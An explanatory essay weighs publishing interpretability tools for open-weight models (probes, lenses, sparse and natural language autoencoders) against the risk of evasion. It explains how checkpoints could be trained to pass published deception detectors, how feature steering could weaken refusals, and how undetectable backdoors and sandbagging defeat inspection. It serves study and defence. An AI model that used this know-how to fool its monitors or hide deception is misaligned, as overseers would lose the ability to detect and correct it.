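# Publishing probes, lenses and dictionaries for open-weight models: research value and evasion risk

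## What is published and who could be deceived

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Examples include the Gemma family from Google, Qwen from Alibaba and Llama from Meta.

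Researchers also publish trained tools for open-weight models that turn the numbers inside a running model into something a person can interpret. The four main types are probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, all called "reading tools" here. Researchers hope these tools can reveal information missing from a model's answers, such as an error the model detected but did not report. But a person who retrains an open-weight model to lie, or to help with crime, can download the same tools and may be able to change the model so that a tool misses a behaviour the model still has. This is called evasion, and the risk of it is the main argument against publishing reading tools.

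### Inside the model

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token is an activation. The blog post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the oldest of the lenses, uses a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

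Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running sum is the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, describes as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, it holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, multiplying it by the fixed unembedding matrix W_U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Gemma Scope*, a Google DeepMind paper by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), calls the residual stream the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it the natural place to look inside a model.

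Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour. The fine-tuner chooses examples and a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the fine-tuner wants, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint, and people often share their fine-tuned checkpoints. New weights produce new activations, so a tool fitted to the original model may read the fine-tuned one badly even if nobody intended that. But ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave much of the original model in place. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) made sparse autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the ones from the raw versions a little more. Earlier DeepMind work had found that most of the learned features carry over.

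### One activation, four tools

Suppose someone has fine-tuned an open-weight model into a bookkeeping assistant. A user pastes in an invoice whose lines do not add up and asks whether the total is right, and the checkpoint is about to answer "yes". Real activations have thousands of entries. This invented one, from a middle layer at the last token of the question, has three:

h = (2, 1, −1)

A linear probe is a small classifier for one property. To build it, a researcher collects activations from two labelled sets of texts, say false answers and honest ones, and fits a vector w and an offset b so that

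sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for the false answers and near 0 for the honest ones. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With w = (1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = −1, the invoice activation gives 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88. Whoever runs the probe picks a threshold, and at 0.5 this is a hit. For a whole prompt, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, average w·h over all the tokens before they add b. A hit establishes that the property is there to be decoded. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter, which takes an intervention on the activation to settle.

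Lenses need no labels. The logit lens applies the model's own last step to a middle activation, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. In this example, we leave out norm and give the invented model a three-word vocabulary, whose rows in W_U are (0, 2, 0) for "yes", (0, 0, 1) for "wrong" and (0.5, 0, 0) for "total". The scores are 2, −1 and 1 respectively. "Yes" gets about 70% and "wrong" less than 4%, so the lens's output shows no sign of a problem.

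The trick works at all because each layer only adds to a running sum, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. They do not keep it perfectly, and the further back one goes the worse the readout gets. The Jacobian lens corrects for the drift. Its authors take the derivative ∂h_final/∂h_l, which measures how a small push on the activation at layer l moves the final activation at the same token or a later one. They average it over token positions and a thousand prompts, and the average is a single matrix J_l for each layer. The readout decodes J_l·h in place of h:

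softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. Suppose J in the example has the rows (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Then J·h = (1, 0.5, 2), and the scores for "yes", "wrong" and "total" are 1, 2 and 0.5. "Wrong" ranks first at about 63%.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article, found a similar pattern in a real model when it applied both lenses to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 of 34, while the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, before its readout changed to "legs" and "claws". But the Jacobian lens gives noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it has no entry for a concept that needs more than one token. The tools can also disagree about the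 same activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports near-perfect probe accuracy for a hidden concept in some settings where the logit lens did not rank the concept's word highly, so an inspector who relied on that lens alone would miss the concept.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns a dictionary of directions without being given a property to look for. Both Gemma Scope papers use the same pair of formulas, an encoder and a decoder:

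f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

The list f(h) is much longer than h, but nearly all of its entries are zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₀

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the active features, and λ sets the price of each. The function σ enforces the sparsity. Under the TopK rule it keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Under the JumpReLU rule, which Google DeepMind prefers, it zeroes every entry below a threshold learned for that feature. Early SAEs used a plain cut-off at zero together with a penalty on the sum of the entries, the L1 penalty.

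A dictionary for the invoice model could have four features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), no offsets, and an encoder that multiplies h by those same directions. The raw strengths are 2, 1, −1 and 0.4, and TopK with k = 2 keeps the 2 and the 1. Someone who had read the texts that activate these two features might label them "sums that do not match" and "agreeing with the user", which fairly summarizes the checkpoint's situation. The reconstruction is (2, 1, 0), with a squared error of 1. All of that error is in the third coordinate, so this dictionary would lose anything important stored there.

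The newest type is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two language models. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation and writes a text z about it. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only z and has to produce the activation again. Both start as copies of the model under study, the AR cut off after layer l. Training brings down the average of

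‖h − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(h)

The AR learns by regression, and the AV learns by reinforcement learning that rewards smaller reconstruction error. This objective doesn't require z to be readable, so the researchers first trained both modules on summaries written by another model. In early runs without that step, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their trained NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

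For the invoice, the AV might write, "User wants the total confirmed; the lines sum to a different amount; hotel bill." From that text the AR might return (1.8, 0.9, −0.5), which has a squared error of 0.3. If that error were typical, and activations lay at an average squared distance of 1.5 from their mean, the fraction of variance explained would be 1 − 0.3/1.5 = 0.8. The invoice has nothing to do with a hotel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulation, and find that the theme is usually right but the details can be false. A claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

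### What can be downloaded

SAEs are the largest part of what is public. The first Gemma Scope release contained more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Its successor covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes a variant of each SAE for the chat version. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) adds 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models, with k set to 50 or 100. The widest of these SAEs have 64 features for every number in the activation.

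Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers fitted Jacobian lens matrices for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B, and invites outsiders to contribute more. Anthropic's researchers released NLAs for several popular open models with the training code, and an outsider has since trained one for a small Qwen model. The logit lens needs no published file because it uses only the model's own weights. A probe is just one vector and one number, so the labelled examples used to train it are arguably more valuable to publish.

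### Who inspects

Evading interpretability tools is useful only when another party inspects the model's internals and can act on what it finds. Someone who downloads a model, retrains it and runs it on a private computer has nobody to deceive. If the model will write malware on request, its owner already knows that and wants it to. Four parties could plausibly inspect a model and act on the results.

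A model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share checkpoints, could scan uploads. A hosting company, which runs other people's checkpoints on its own machines, could monitor activations while the model answers. A firm that adopts someone else's checkpoint, say to handle customer complaints, could examine it before using it. A regulator, or an auditor acting for one, could demand the weights and test them. All four would have the weights, but they usually wouldn't know what data and loss were used to train the checkpoint from its parent.

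The hosting company is the best equipped of the four. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside vLLM, a common program for serving models to many users at once. A probe on the generation path can abort a request, though vLLM usually produces at least one more token before stopping. The host chooses whether a request continues unchecked or ends when a probe takes too long. Probes that only observe run alongside generation and, by default, drop data under heavy load rather than slow the model. Hubs, adopting firms and regulators could inspect too, but it is much less clear that any of them does so by reading activations.

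Undercurrent comes without trained probes, so a host has to supply them. The easiest option is a public tool made for the parent model, but an uploader could have practised evading that same tool. A probe fitted in-house on the customer's uploaded checkpoint avoids this weakness, but someone has to collect the examples and refit the probe for each new upload.

The inspector's position also limits which tools are practical. An NLA writes around 500 tokens for every activation it explains, and its makers find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript much longer than ten thousand tokens. It therefore suits a firm or an auditor studying a few conversations closely. A host watching live traffic needs a tool whose compute use is closer to a probe's. A hub or a firm examines the model only on prompts it chooses. If a checkpoint misbehaves only on some rare phrase, the activations on all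 other prompts may contain nothing suspicious, and the checkpoint can pass the check without any evasion.

### Three worries

The most direct worry is a checkpoint trained to pass a published tool. In the invoice example, the assistant would still confirm false totals, but its probe score would have fallen from 0.88 to 0.1. Developers already use reading tools in training for good purposes. The Qwen Team added a term to the fine-tuning loss that suppresses features tied to a particular language, so that models would stop slipping into Chinese in the middle of an English answer. The term was meant to reduce both the feature activations and the language switching, and counting stray Chinese characters in the output is enough to check that the switching fell too.

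When a model's deception score falls after fine-tuning, the model may have become more honest, or it may still deceive in a form the tool does not detect. An inspector needs separate evidence about the model's behaviour to tell which, but that evidence is hard to get, which is why the inspector is reading activations.

A different worry concerns steering, where the published tool helps someone push a model towards harm. A feature direction from an SAE can be added to an activation as well as read from it. *Qwen-Scope* gives the usual formula:

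h' = h + αd

where d is the direction and α the strength, negative to suppress the feature. Take α = 3 and the direction for "agreeing with the user", and the invoice activation becomes (2, 4, −1). The Jacobian lens now scores "yes" at 4 and "wrong" at 2, the reverse of the earlier order.

Lenses and NLAs allow similar interventions. Swapping "spider" for "ant" along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from eight legs to six. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's text to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and turned the difference into a direction. Steering the model with that direction worked about half the time. These demonstrations are harmless, but the same arithmetic would apply to a direction connected with refusing dangerous requests.

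Steering doesn't involve deceiving anyone, so it matters even when someone runs a model on a private computer. But people can also use methods that need no published tool, especially fine-tuning and abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing. The relevant measure is therefore marginal risk, the harm that publication adds beyond what would happen without it.

The last worry is that someone could use a published tool as a stand-in for a detector that a company keeps private, practising on the public one in the hope that whatever gets past it will also get past the private one. For example, work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that now check for misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and nobody outside Google has the weights of those probes or of Gemini.

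A public detector is a better stand-in for a private one when the two have more in common. If a hub keeps a secret probe for Qwen checkpoints and a public SAE exists for the same Qwen model, both read the same activations, and success against one may well carry over to the other. For a closed model such as Gemini, public tools read a different network, so the link is far weaker. Even on a shared model, the private detector may use another layer, other training examples and another threshold, and it need not be linear. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that weigh tokens unequally or take the highest score instead of the average. They also trained many copies of their probes from different random starting points, because the copies varied a good deal in quality. Their strongest arrangement passes uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a full language model, and someone practising on a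 public probe gets no practice against that second check. Even so, private detectors are not safe from evasion, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements do little against attackers who keep adapting.

### Control of data and control of weights

These worries differ considerably depending on what the would-be evader controls. Someone who owns the weights can choose the training loss, see every activation, and run any published tool before handing the checkpoint to an inspector. Everything above about a checkpoint trained to pass a tool assumes an evader with this access.

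Many companies instead sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model, and the weights never leave the company's machines. The customer controls only the data, so they cannot add a reading tool to the training loss. The company has both the parent model and the new checkpoint, and it can fit a fresh probe to the new activations at any time.

A published tool can help a customer who can only submit data. If the service fine-tunes an open-weight model, the customer can download the same model and test data on it before uploading anything, though the company still receives only text. Features can also help the customer choose that text. The Qwen Team used them for the opposite purpose, to decide what kinds of safety examples to write. If the model is closed, the customer has no copy to test on and no public tool that reads it.

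An experiment in which researchers write the loss themselves measures the danger from people who have the weights and can do the same. It probably overstates the danger from customers of a fine-tuning service, who control only the training examples. The size of the overstatement depends on how much training examples alone can change a tool's readings.

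## What publication adds for someone who already has the weights

Someone who owns a checkpoint may get past an inspection even if nobody has published a tool for reading it. The inspector may try the wrong prompts, rely on a weak probe or never look at the activations. Publication is responsible only for the increase in the chance of success:

marginal risk = (P_published − P_withheld) × harm

P_published is the chance of successful evasion with the tool published, P_withheld is the chance with it withheld, and harm is the damage a successful evasion does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model hub screens uploads for checkpoints trained to lie, and 30% of those checkpoints pass while the hub keeps its reading tool private. If 50% would pass after publication, publication raises the chance of evasion by 20 percentage points. But if fine-tuners can build a close substitute in an afternoon,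 perhaps 48% pass even with the hub's tool private, and publication adds 2 points. The increase can't exceed 1 − P_withheld, so if an inspection already misses 95% of lying checkpoints, publication can add at most 5 points.

The same subtraction works for steering, with successful misuse in place of successful evasion. P_withheld is probably already high for steering, because fine-tuning and abliteration can remove a model's refusals.

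P_withheld depends on what fine-tuners would obtain by other means, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call counterfactual possession in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They were writing after OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 and other groups had justified releasing similar models by arguing that attackers could build their own. Attackers might discover the knowledge independently, get it from one another, or wait until another research group publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard the last route, along with the argument that similar work is already public, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Under this rule, a laboratory may consider whether fine-tuners could fit a lens themselves, but not whether a rival has published one. The rule is sensible for tools that don't exist yet, but harder to accept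 for files that people have already downloaded, since withholding another copy does not recall them.

Publishing a detector can make evasion more likely. A published detector always gives the same activation the same score, and anyone with the file can compute that score and include it in a training objective. If the detector is withheld, someone with the weights could still train against a rebuilt version. The benefit of withholding therefore depends on how hard the detector is to rebuild and how closely the rebuilt version matches the one the inspector uses.

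### The cost of rebuilding

A linear probe is the smallest of the tools. Llama 3.1 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe for one layer has 4,097 numbers, including the offset. A laptop can fit it in seconds once it has the activations. Labelling the examples takes more work, because someone has to know which answers are lies. That is often the hard part for an auditor, but a fine-tuner who trained the checkpoint to lie already knows and can label the examples more easily.

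A Jacobian lens is far larger, but fitting one takes only the frozen model and some unlabelled prompts, as *U-Space* (2026) describes. *jspace-lenses*, an outside replication, provides a lens for Llama 3.1 8B with one matrix for each of 32 layers:

32 × 4,096² = 536,870,912

These 537 million numbers come from 1,000 prompts. So few are enough because the numbers are averages of derivatives and require no optimisation. Anthropic's default recipe uses sequences of 128 tokens, or 128,000 tokens in total, about the length of a long novel. In tests reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, as few as 10 prompts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, an older tool trained to predict the model's final output.

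Most of the compute goes into the derivatives. The standard recipe makes one backward pass through the network for every coordinate of the activation, on every prompt. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis on the forum LessWrong, measured the running time for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and activations of 1,024 numbers. On one L4, a modest data-centre graphics card, 1,000 prompts took about 6.7 hours and 100 prompts took 40 minutes. Llama 3.1 8B has about 22 times as many parameters, and its activations are four times as wide. If running time grows in proportion to both, the full recipe would take roughly 600 hours on hardware of that speed, and the 100-prompt version about 60. *jspace-lenses* used an estimator based on random projections, which takes less compute.

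Hobbyists have fitted their own lenses with limited resources. *JLence* is one person's reimplementation of the method from its written description. It takes a few hundred lines of code and has run on an Apple laptop with models of up to 9 billion parameters. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, describes fitting a lens on a laptop in 11 hours for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers lenses for eight models, the largest with about 280 billion parameters, each fitted on 25 prompts. If Anthropic had published the method but not the matrices, a determined fine-tuner would have needed a few more days.

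Keeping the method secret as well as the lens would have been a different decision because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, many people can recreate a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have had the original idea. The Jacobian lens method can no longer be kept secret.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take far more resources to train than lenses do. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE in Gemma Scope on 4 to 16 billion tokens, at least 30,000 times as much text as the lens recipe uses. The release contains more than 2,000 SAEs, counting variants with different sparsity. Producing it took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of saved activations, enough to fill some 20,000 one-terabyte drives. Very few fine-tuners could repeat this. The researchers say they published the SAEs because the high cost of training them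 had kept people outside industry from using SAEs ambitiously.

But an evader needs only one dictionary, not the whole suite, if the inspector reads one layer with one SAE. Gemma Scope's figures give a rough idea of the compute and storage this requires. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. Training on eight billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches, or roughly 24 hours once the activations are on disk. Storing those activations for one location in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes. This would be an ordinary project for a company, though a serious one for one person. Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute, since each one requires training two more language models.

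The evader may not need the same type of tool as the one they want to evade. If training against a deception probe, which takes little compute to build, also fools an SAE, the compute needed to train an SAE offers little protection. Only experiments can measure how well evasion transfers between tools.

Withholding lenses hinders evasion least, because the method is public and someone with the weights needs only ordinary text to fit one. Withholding a complete suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hinders it most. For probes, only the labelled data could be worth withholding.

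### How closely a rebuilt tool matches

A rebuilt tool may still differ from the auditor's own. Anyone who fits a Jacobian lens must choose whether to take derivatives of the last layer or the one before it, whether to hold the attention pattern fixed, which token positions to skip, and whether to average by mean or median. Anthropic's researchers compared several ways of fitting the lens and found the results fairly consistent, so two lenses fitted competently to the same model should mostly agree.

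The agreement is weaker in the early layers. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, and that in GPT-2 medium it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Layer 4 would therefore need about 16 times as many prompts to match layer 20's accuracy. According to the notes to *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, a planned set of lenses for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shallow layers can remain unreliable even after 1,000 prompts.

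A rebuilt lens can also be wrong without anyone noticing. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four attempts that got the conventions wrong. All four gave plausible numbers, and the errors were found only by comparing the results with a published lens. A published file therefore lets researchers check a rebuilt lens before they publish results from it, and lets careful evaders check one before they practise against it.

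Probes give an inspector more room to differ from what has been published, since two people trying to detect deception may disagree even about what counts as deception. An inspector can also fit a new probe to the uploaded checkpoint, and that probe won't be in any published file. However, a fine-tuner who knows the recipe can run it on their own checkpoint before uploading. Experiments are needed to determine whether a newly fitted probe recovers what the fine-tuner tried to hide.

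### Ciphers have keys

People who argue against secrecy often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, all the security lies in the key, a short secret that the correspondents share. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the general version, that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have as few secrets as possible and they should be easy to replace. Easy replacement comes from Kerckhoffs's next requirement, that the correspondents can change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, observe that this requirement is often forgotten.

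Detectors have no obvious equivalent of a cipher key. The nearest thing in a probe is its list of weights. But a good cipher key is chosen at random from an enormous set, and a key with one wrong digit decrypts nothing. Probe weights are fitted to a property that is present in the activations, so another person who fits the same property should get similar weights, which may be good enough. The probe in the invoice example, with weights (1, 0.5, −0.5), gave a score of 0.88. A rebuilt probe with weights (0.9, 0.6, −0.4) and the same offset scores the same activation at 0.86.

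A probe is also harder to replace than a cipher key, which an army can change without weakening the cipher. A hub could refit its probe every month on new examples or at another layer, but each new probe has to detect the same lies in the same model, so the probes will probably resemble one another. The hub would also have to test each one for false alarms before relying on it.

Kerckhoffs's advice about design carries over much better. He told designers to assume that the enemy has the system, but they can do that without ever publishing it. An inspector following this advice would test a detector against people who have a copy, and would trust it only as far as it held up. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue for transparency in AI but grant that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying mainly on secrecy,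 because it gives false confidence and tends to make designs worse over time. They also describe the usual compromise in computer security, graded disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the developer first and the public later.

Another argument for openness is that outsiders find flaws and get them fixed. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this as a game in which hackers choose which system to examine. (Sunoo Park is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.) Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad ones exploit them and usually gain more. The game assigns a cost to examining closed systems but not open ones, and a hacker's chance of finding a flaw first depends on skill.

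Suppose a flaw in a closed system is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 2 to a good one, and the system costs 3 to examine. If each has an even chance of finding the flaw first, the bad hacker expects 5 − 3 = 2 and takes part, while the good hacker expects 1 − 3 = −2 and stays away. Park and Park prove that whenever anyone examines the closed systems, bad hackers' share of the value won is larger than their share of the population on closed systems and smaller on open ones. With enough hackers, and a further assumption about their rewards, a bad hacker is also less likely to be the first to find the flaw in any open system than in any closed one.

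The theorem depends on many people examining the system. If an average of five people do, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. With an average of one, it is about 37%, and a probe for a single open-weight model may not attract many more than one person.

A bigger obstacle is that Park and Park's game ends when someone finds the flaw. In software, a good hacker's report leads to a patch. But if a detector's weakness is that people can train against it, a fine-tuner can still exploit that weakness after a researcher demonstrates it, until someone builds a better detector. And if a fine-tuner can easily rebuild the detector, keeping it closed does not impose the burden that the result depends on. Park and Park's result supports publishing detectors when inspectors can act on what outsiders report, but their proof does not show that inspectors can do so.

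### Attack, defence and who gains

Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from computer security. Software flaws can usually be patched easily and completely, and the patches spread automatically, but this is less true in other fields. In their example, a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. They therefore list the conditions under which published knowledge helps attackers more than defenders.

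Publication helps attackers less if they would have had the knowledge anyway (counterfactual possession), and more if they can absorb and apply the research. Their ability to do so depends on whether they read the work, whether it is sufficient without a large further investment, and whether defensive knowledge can be used for attack. For example, Shevlane and Dafoe note that the design of a detection system can help people avoid detection. They cite work on Grover, a 2019 model that generated fake news. Articles that had passed a detector's filter were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count the possibility of training against a detector as a reason not to make it freely available.

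The concern applies to reading tools, which analyze activations, as well as to Grover's detector, which analyzed finished text. It is the framework's strongest point against publishing a detector that an inspector relies on.

People gain most from a publication when they can use the knowledge but couldn't produce it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Few people are in this zone for a Jacobian lens, because someone who can write a custom training loss can probably also write the few hundred lines of code needed to fit the lens. Many more are in it for a full SAE suite, since many people can load a file but few can pay to train a suite. Under this framework, trained weights are most useful to people without money for compute. That group includes the occasional evader, but also most academics and small auditing firms.

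How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Solutions are easier to spread for reading tools than for the misuse that Shevlane and Dafoe mostly had in mind. They were worried about AI that exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch centrally. A hub or hosting company, by contrast, can replace its detector for every customer in a day. Whether it has a better detector to install is much less certain, and most of the disagreement about publishing is over that question.

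Overall, they tentatively concluded that publication does less for security in AI than in computer security, and that its net effect would be negative in a significant fraction of cases. They set aside the scientific benefits of publishing, so this conclusion is only one input to a release decision.

### What inspection cannot rule out

This assumes that a good enough detector would find the hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no efficient detector can find a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output when the input contains a signal known to the attacker. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes every accuracy test, but the firm can tell any applicant how to alter a few details so that the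 bank approves the loan.

In the black-box version of the theorem, the inspector can only submit inputs and see outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any model so that no efficient inspector could find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. In the white-box version, the inspector also has the weights and the training data, and still no efficient algorithm can tell the two models apart. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the white-box version for particular ways of training simple networks, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

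Where the white-box version of the theorem holds, it covers every probe, lens and SAE, including those nobody has invented yet, because all of them are efficient computations on weights and prompts. A clean reading from these tools therefore cannot certify a model from an untrusted trainer. Withholding a tool does not help either, because if a backdoor defeats every efficient inspection, P_published and P_withheld are practically equal and publishing the tool adds almost no risk.

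Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove white-box undetectability for backdoors in large language models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks, but its proof that such backdoors can exist does not show that they are common.

Ordinary backdoors can be quite visible in a model's weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, using the weights alone and without running the models. The method failed against a trainer who had adapted to it.

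*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one class of attacks cannot have this kind of protection. If the secret trigger condition enters training only through the labels on the examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the condition by running the same training procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor of this type that both worked and resisted recovery. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an inspector facing an unfamiliar checkpoint usually lacks. The result is also less reassuring about attackers who own the weights than about customers of a fine-tuning service, because owners can change the weights in other ways.

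Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may contain a backdoor, and they call for defences that work without detecting it. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure honestly, but this takes a lot of resources and does not suit cases where the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise. Adding random noise to each input can stop the secret signal from triggering the backdoor, but only if there is a limit on how strong the signal can be. They also proved that some backdoors survive when the customer trains the model a little further after delivery.

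## Experiments on whether a detector survives fine-tuning

Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs describe the worst that a hostile trainer could do. Experiments on real models cover more ordinary cases, measuring how much a detector misses when the texts or weights differ from those its makers used. In many of these experiments, the detectors missed a good deal even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

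### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

A deception probe can fail even without fine-tuning, because the lies it is used on may differ from the lies its builders collected. Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive answer gets a higher score than a random honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of lies the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags.

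Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception in 2025, and several later studies reuse their data. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that those probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. But if only 100 answers in 100,000 are lies, a probe that catches 95 of them at that rate also flags about 1,000 honest answers, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers is a lie.

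The scores drop when the subject changes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on one of Goldowsky-Dill's datasets, a set of role-playing scenarios, using activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then tested the probe on three other Goldowsky-Dill datasets. The AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on the two insider-trading datasets, and 0.61 on the dataset about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

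The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and the activations still contained the relevant information. Probes that Yoo and Skapars trained directly on the three new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, even though they could use only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. The original probe had learned a direction that separates honest from deceptive role-play but is much less informative elsewhere.

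Yoo and Skapars then used a search to choose among the 100 components, using labelled examples from the new datasets, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-play alone. With between 8 and 15 components, the probe's score rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on one dataset and from 0.61 to 0.83 on the other. An inspector rarely has labelled examples of a new kind of lie, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs none. A language model read the texts at the two extremes of each component and judged which contrasts would carry over to other subjects. Probes restricted to the components it chose scored 0.88 and 0.66, a good recovery on the first dataset and a small one on the second. The study covered only one model at one layer.

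Some researchers had hoped that SAE features would make probes more reliable, since each feature should stand for one concept. In a LessWrong discussion, a researcher whose team had tried this on harmful requests reported that plain linear probes did better. Sam Marks of Anthropic replied that even a perfect dictionary might not make probes generalise much better, and he saw the result as a limit of interpretability in general more than of SAEs.

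Cundy and Gleave got a similar result without changing the subject. They built a lie detector from 1,598 public SAE features whose descriptions related to deception, and it reached an AUROC of 0.903. A plain probe on the same data reached 0.993 and stayed well ahead when both detectors had only 300 labelled examples. So for a known kind of lie, a published dictionary is a poor substitute for a few hundred labelled examples.

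### Dictionaries on changed weights

Changed weights are a separate source of error. This error is easiest to test for in SAEs, because measuring how well a dictionary rebuilds an activation requires no labels. The usual test applies SAEs trained on a base model, which only continues text, to the chat version the developer fine-tuned from it.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Llama Scope* on the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted the text of 4,000 chat histories. They tested two SAEs for each of 32 layers and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. For the wider SAE at layer 15, the substitution raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. They warn against reading the smaller increase as a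 better fit, since predicting chat text may be less sensitive to errors.

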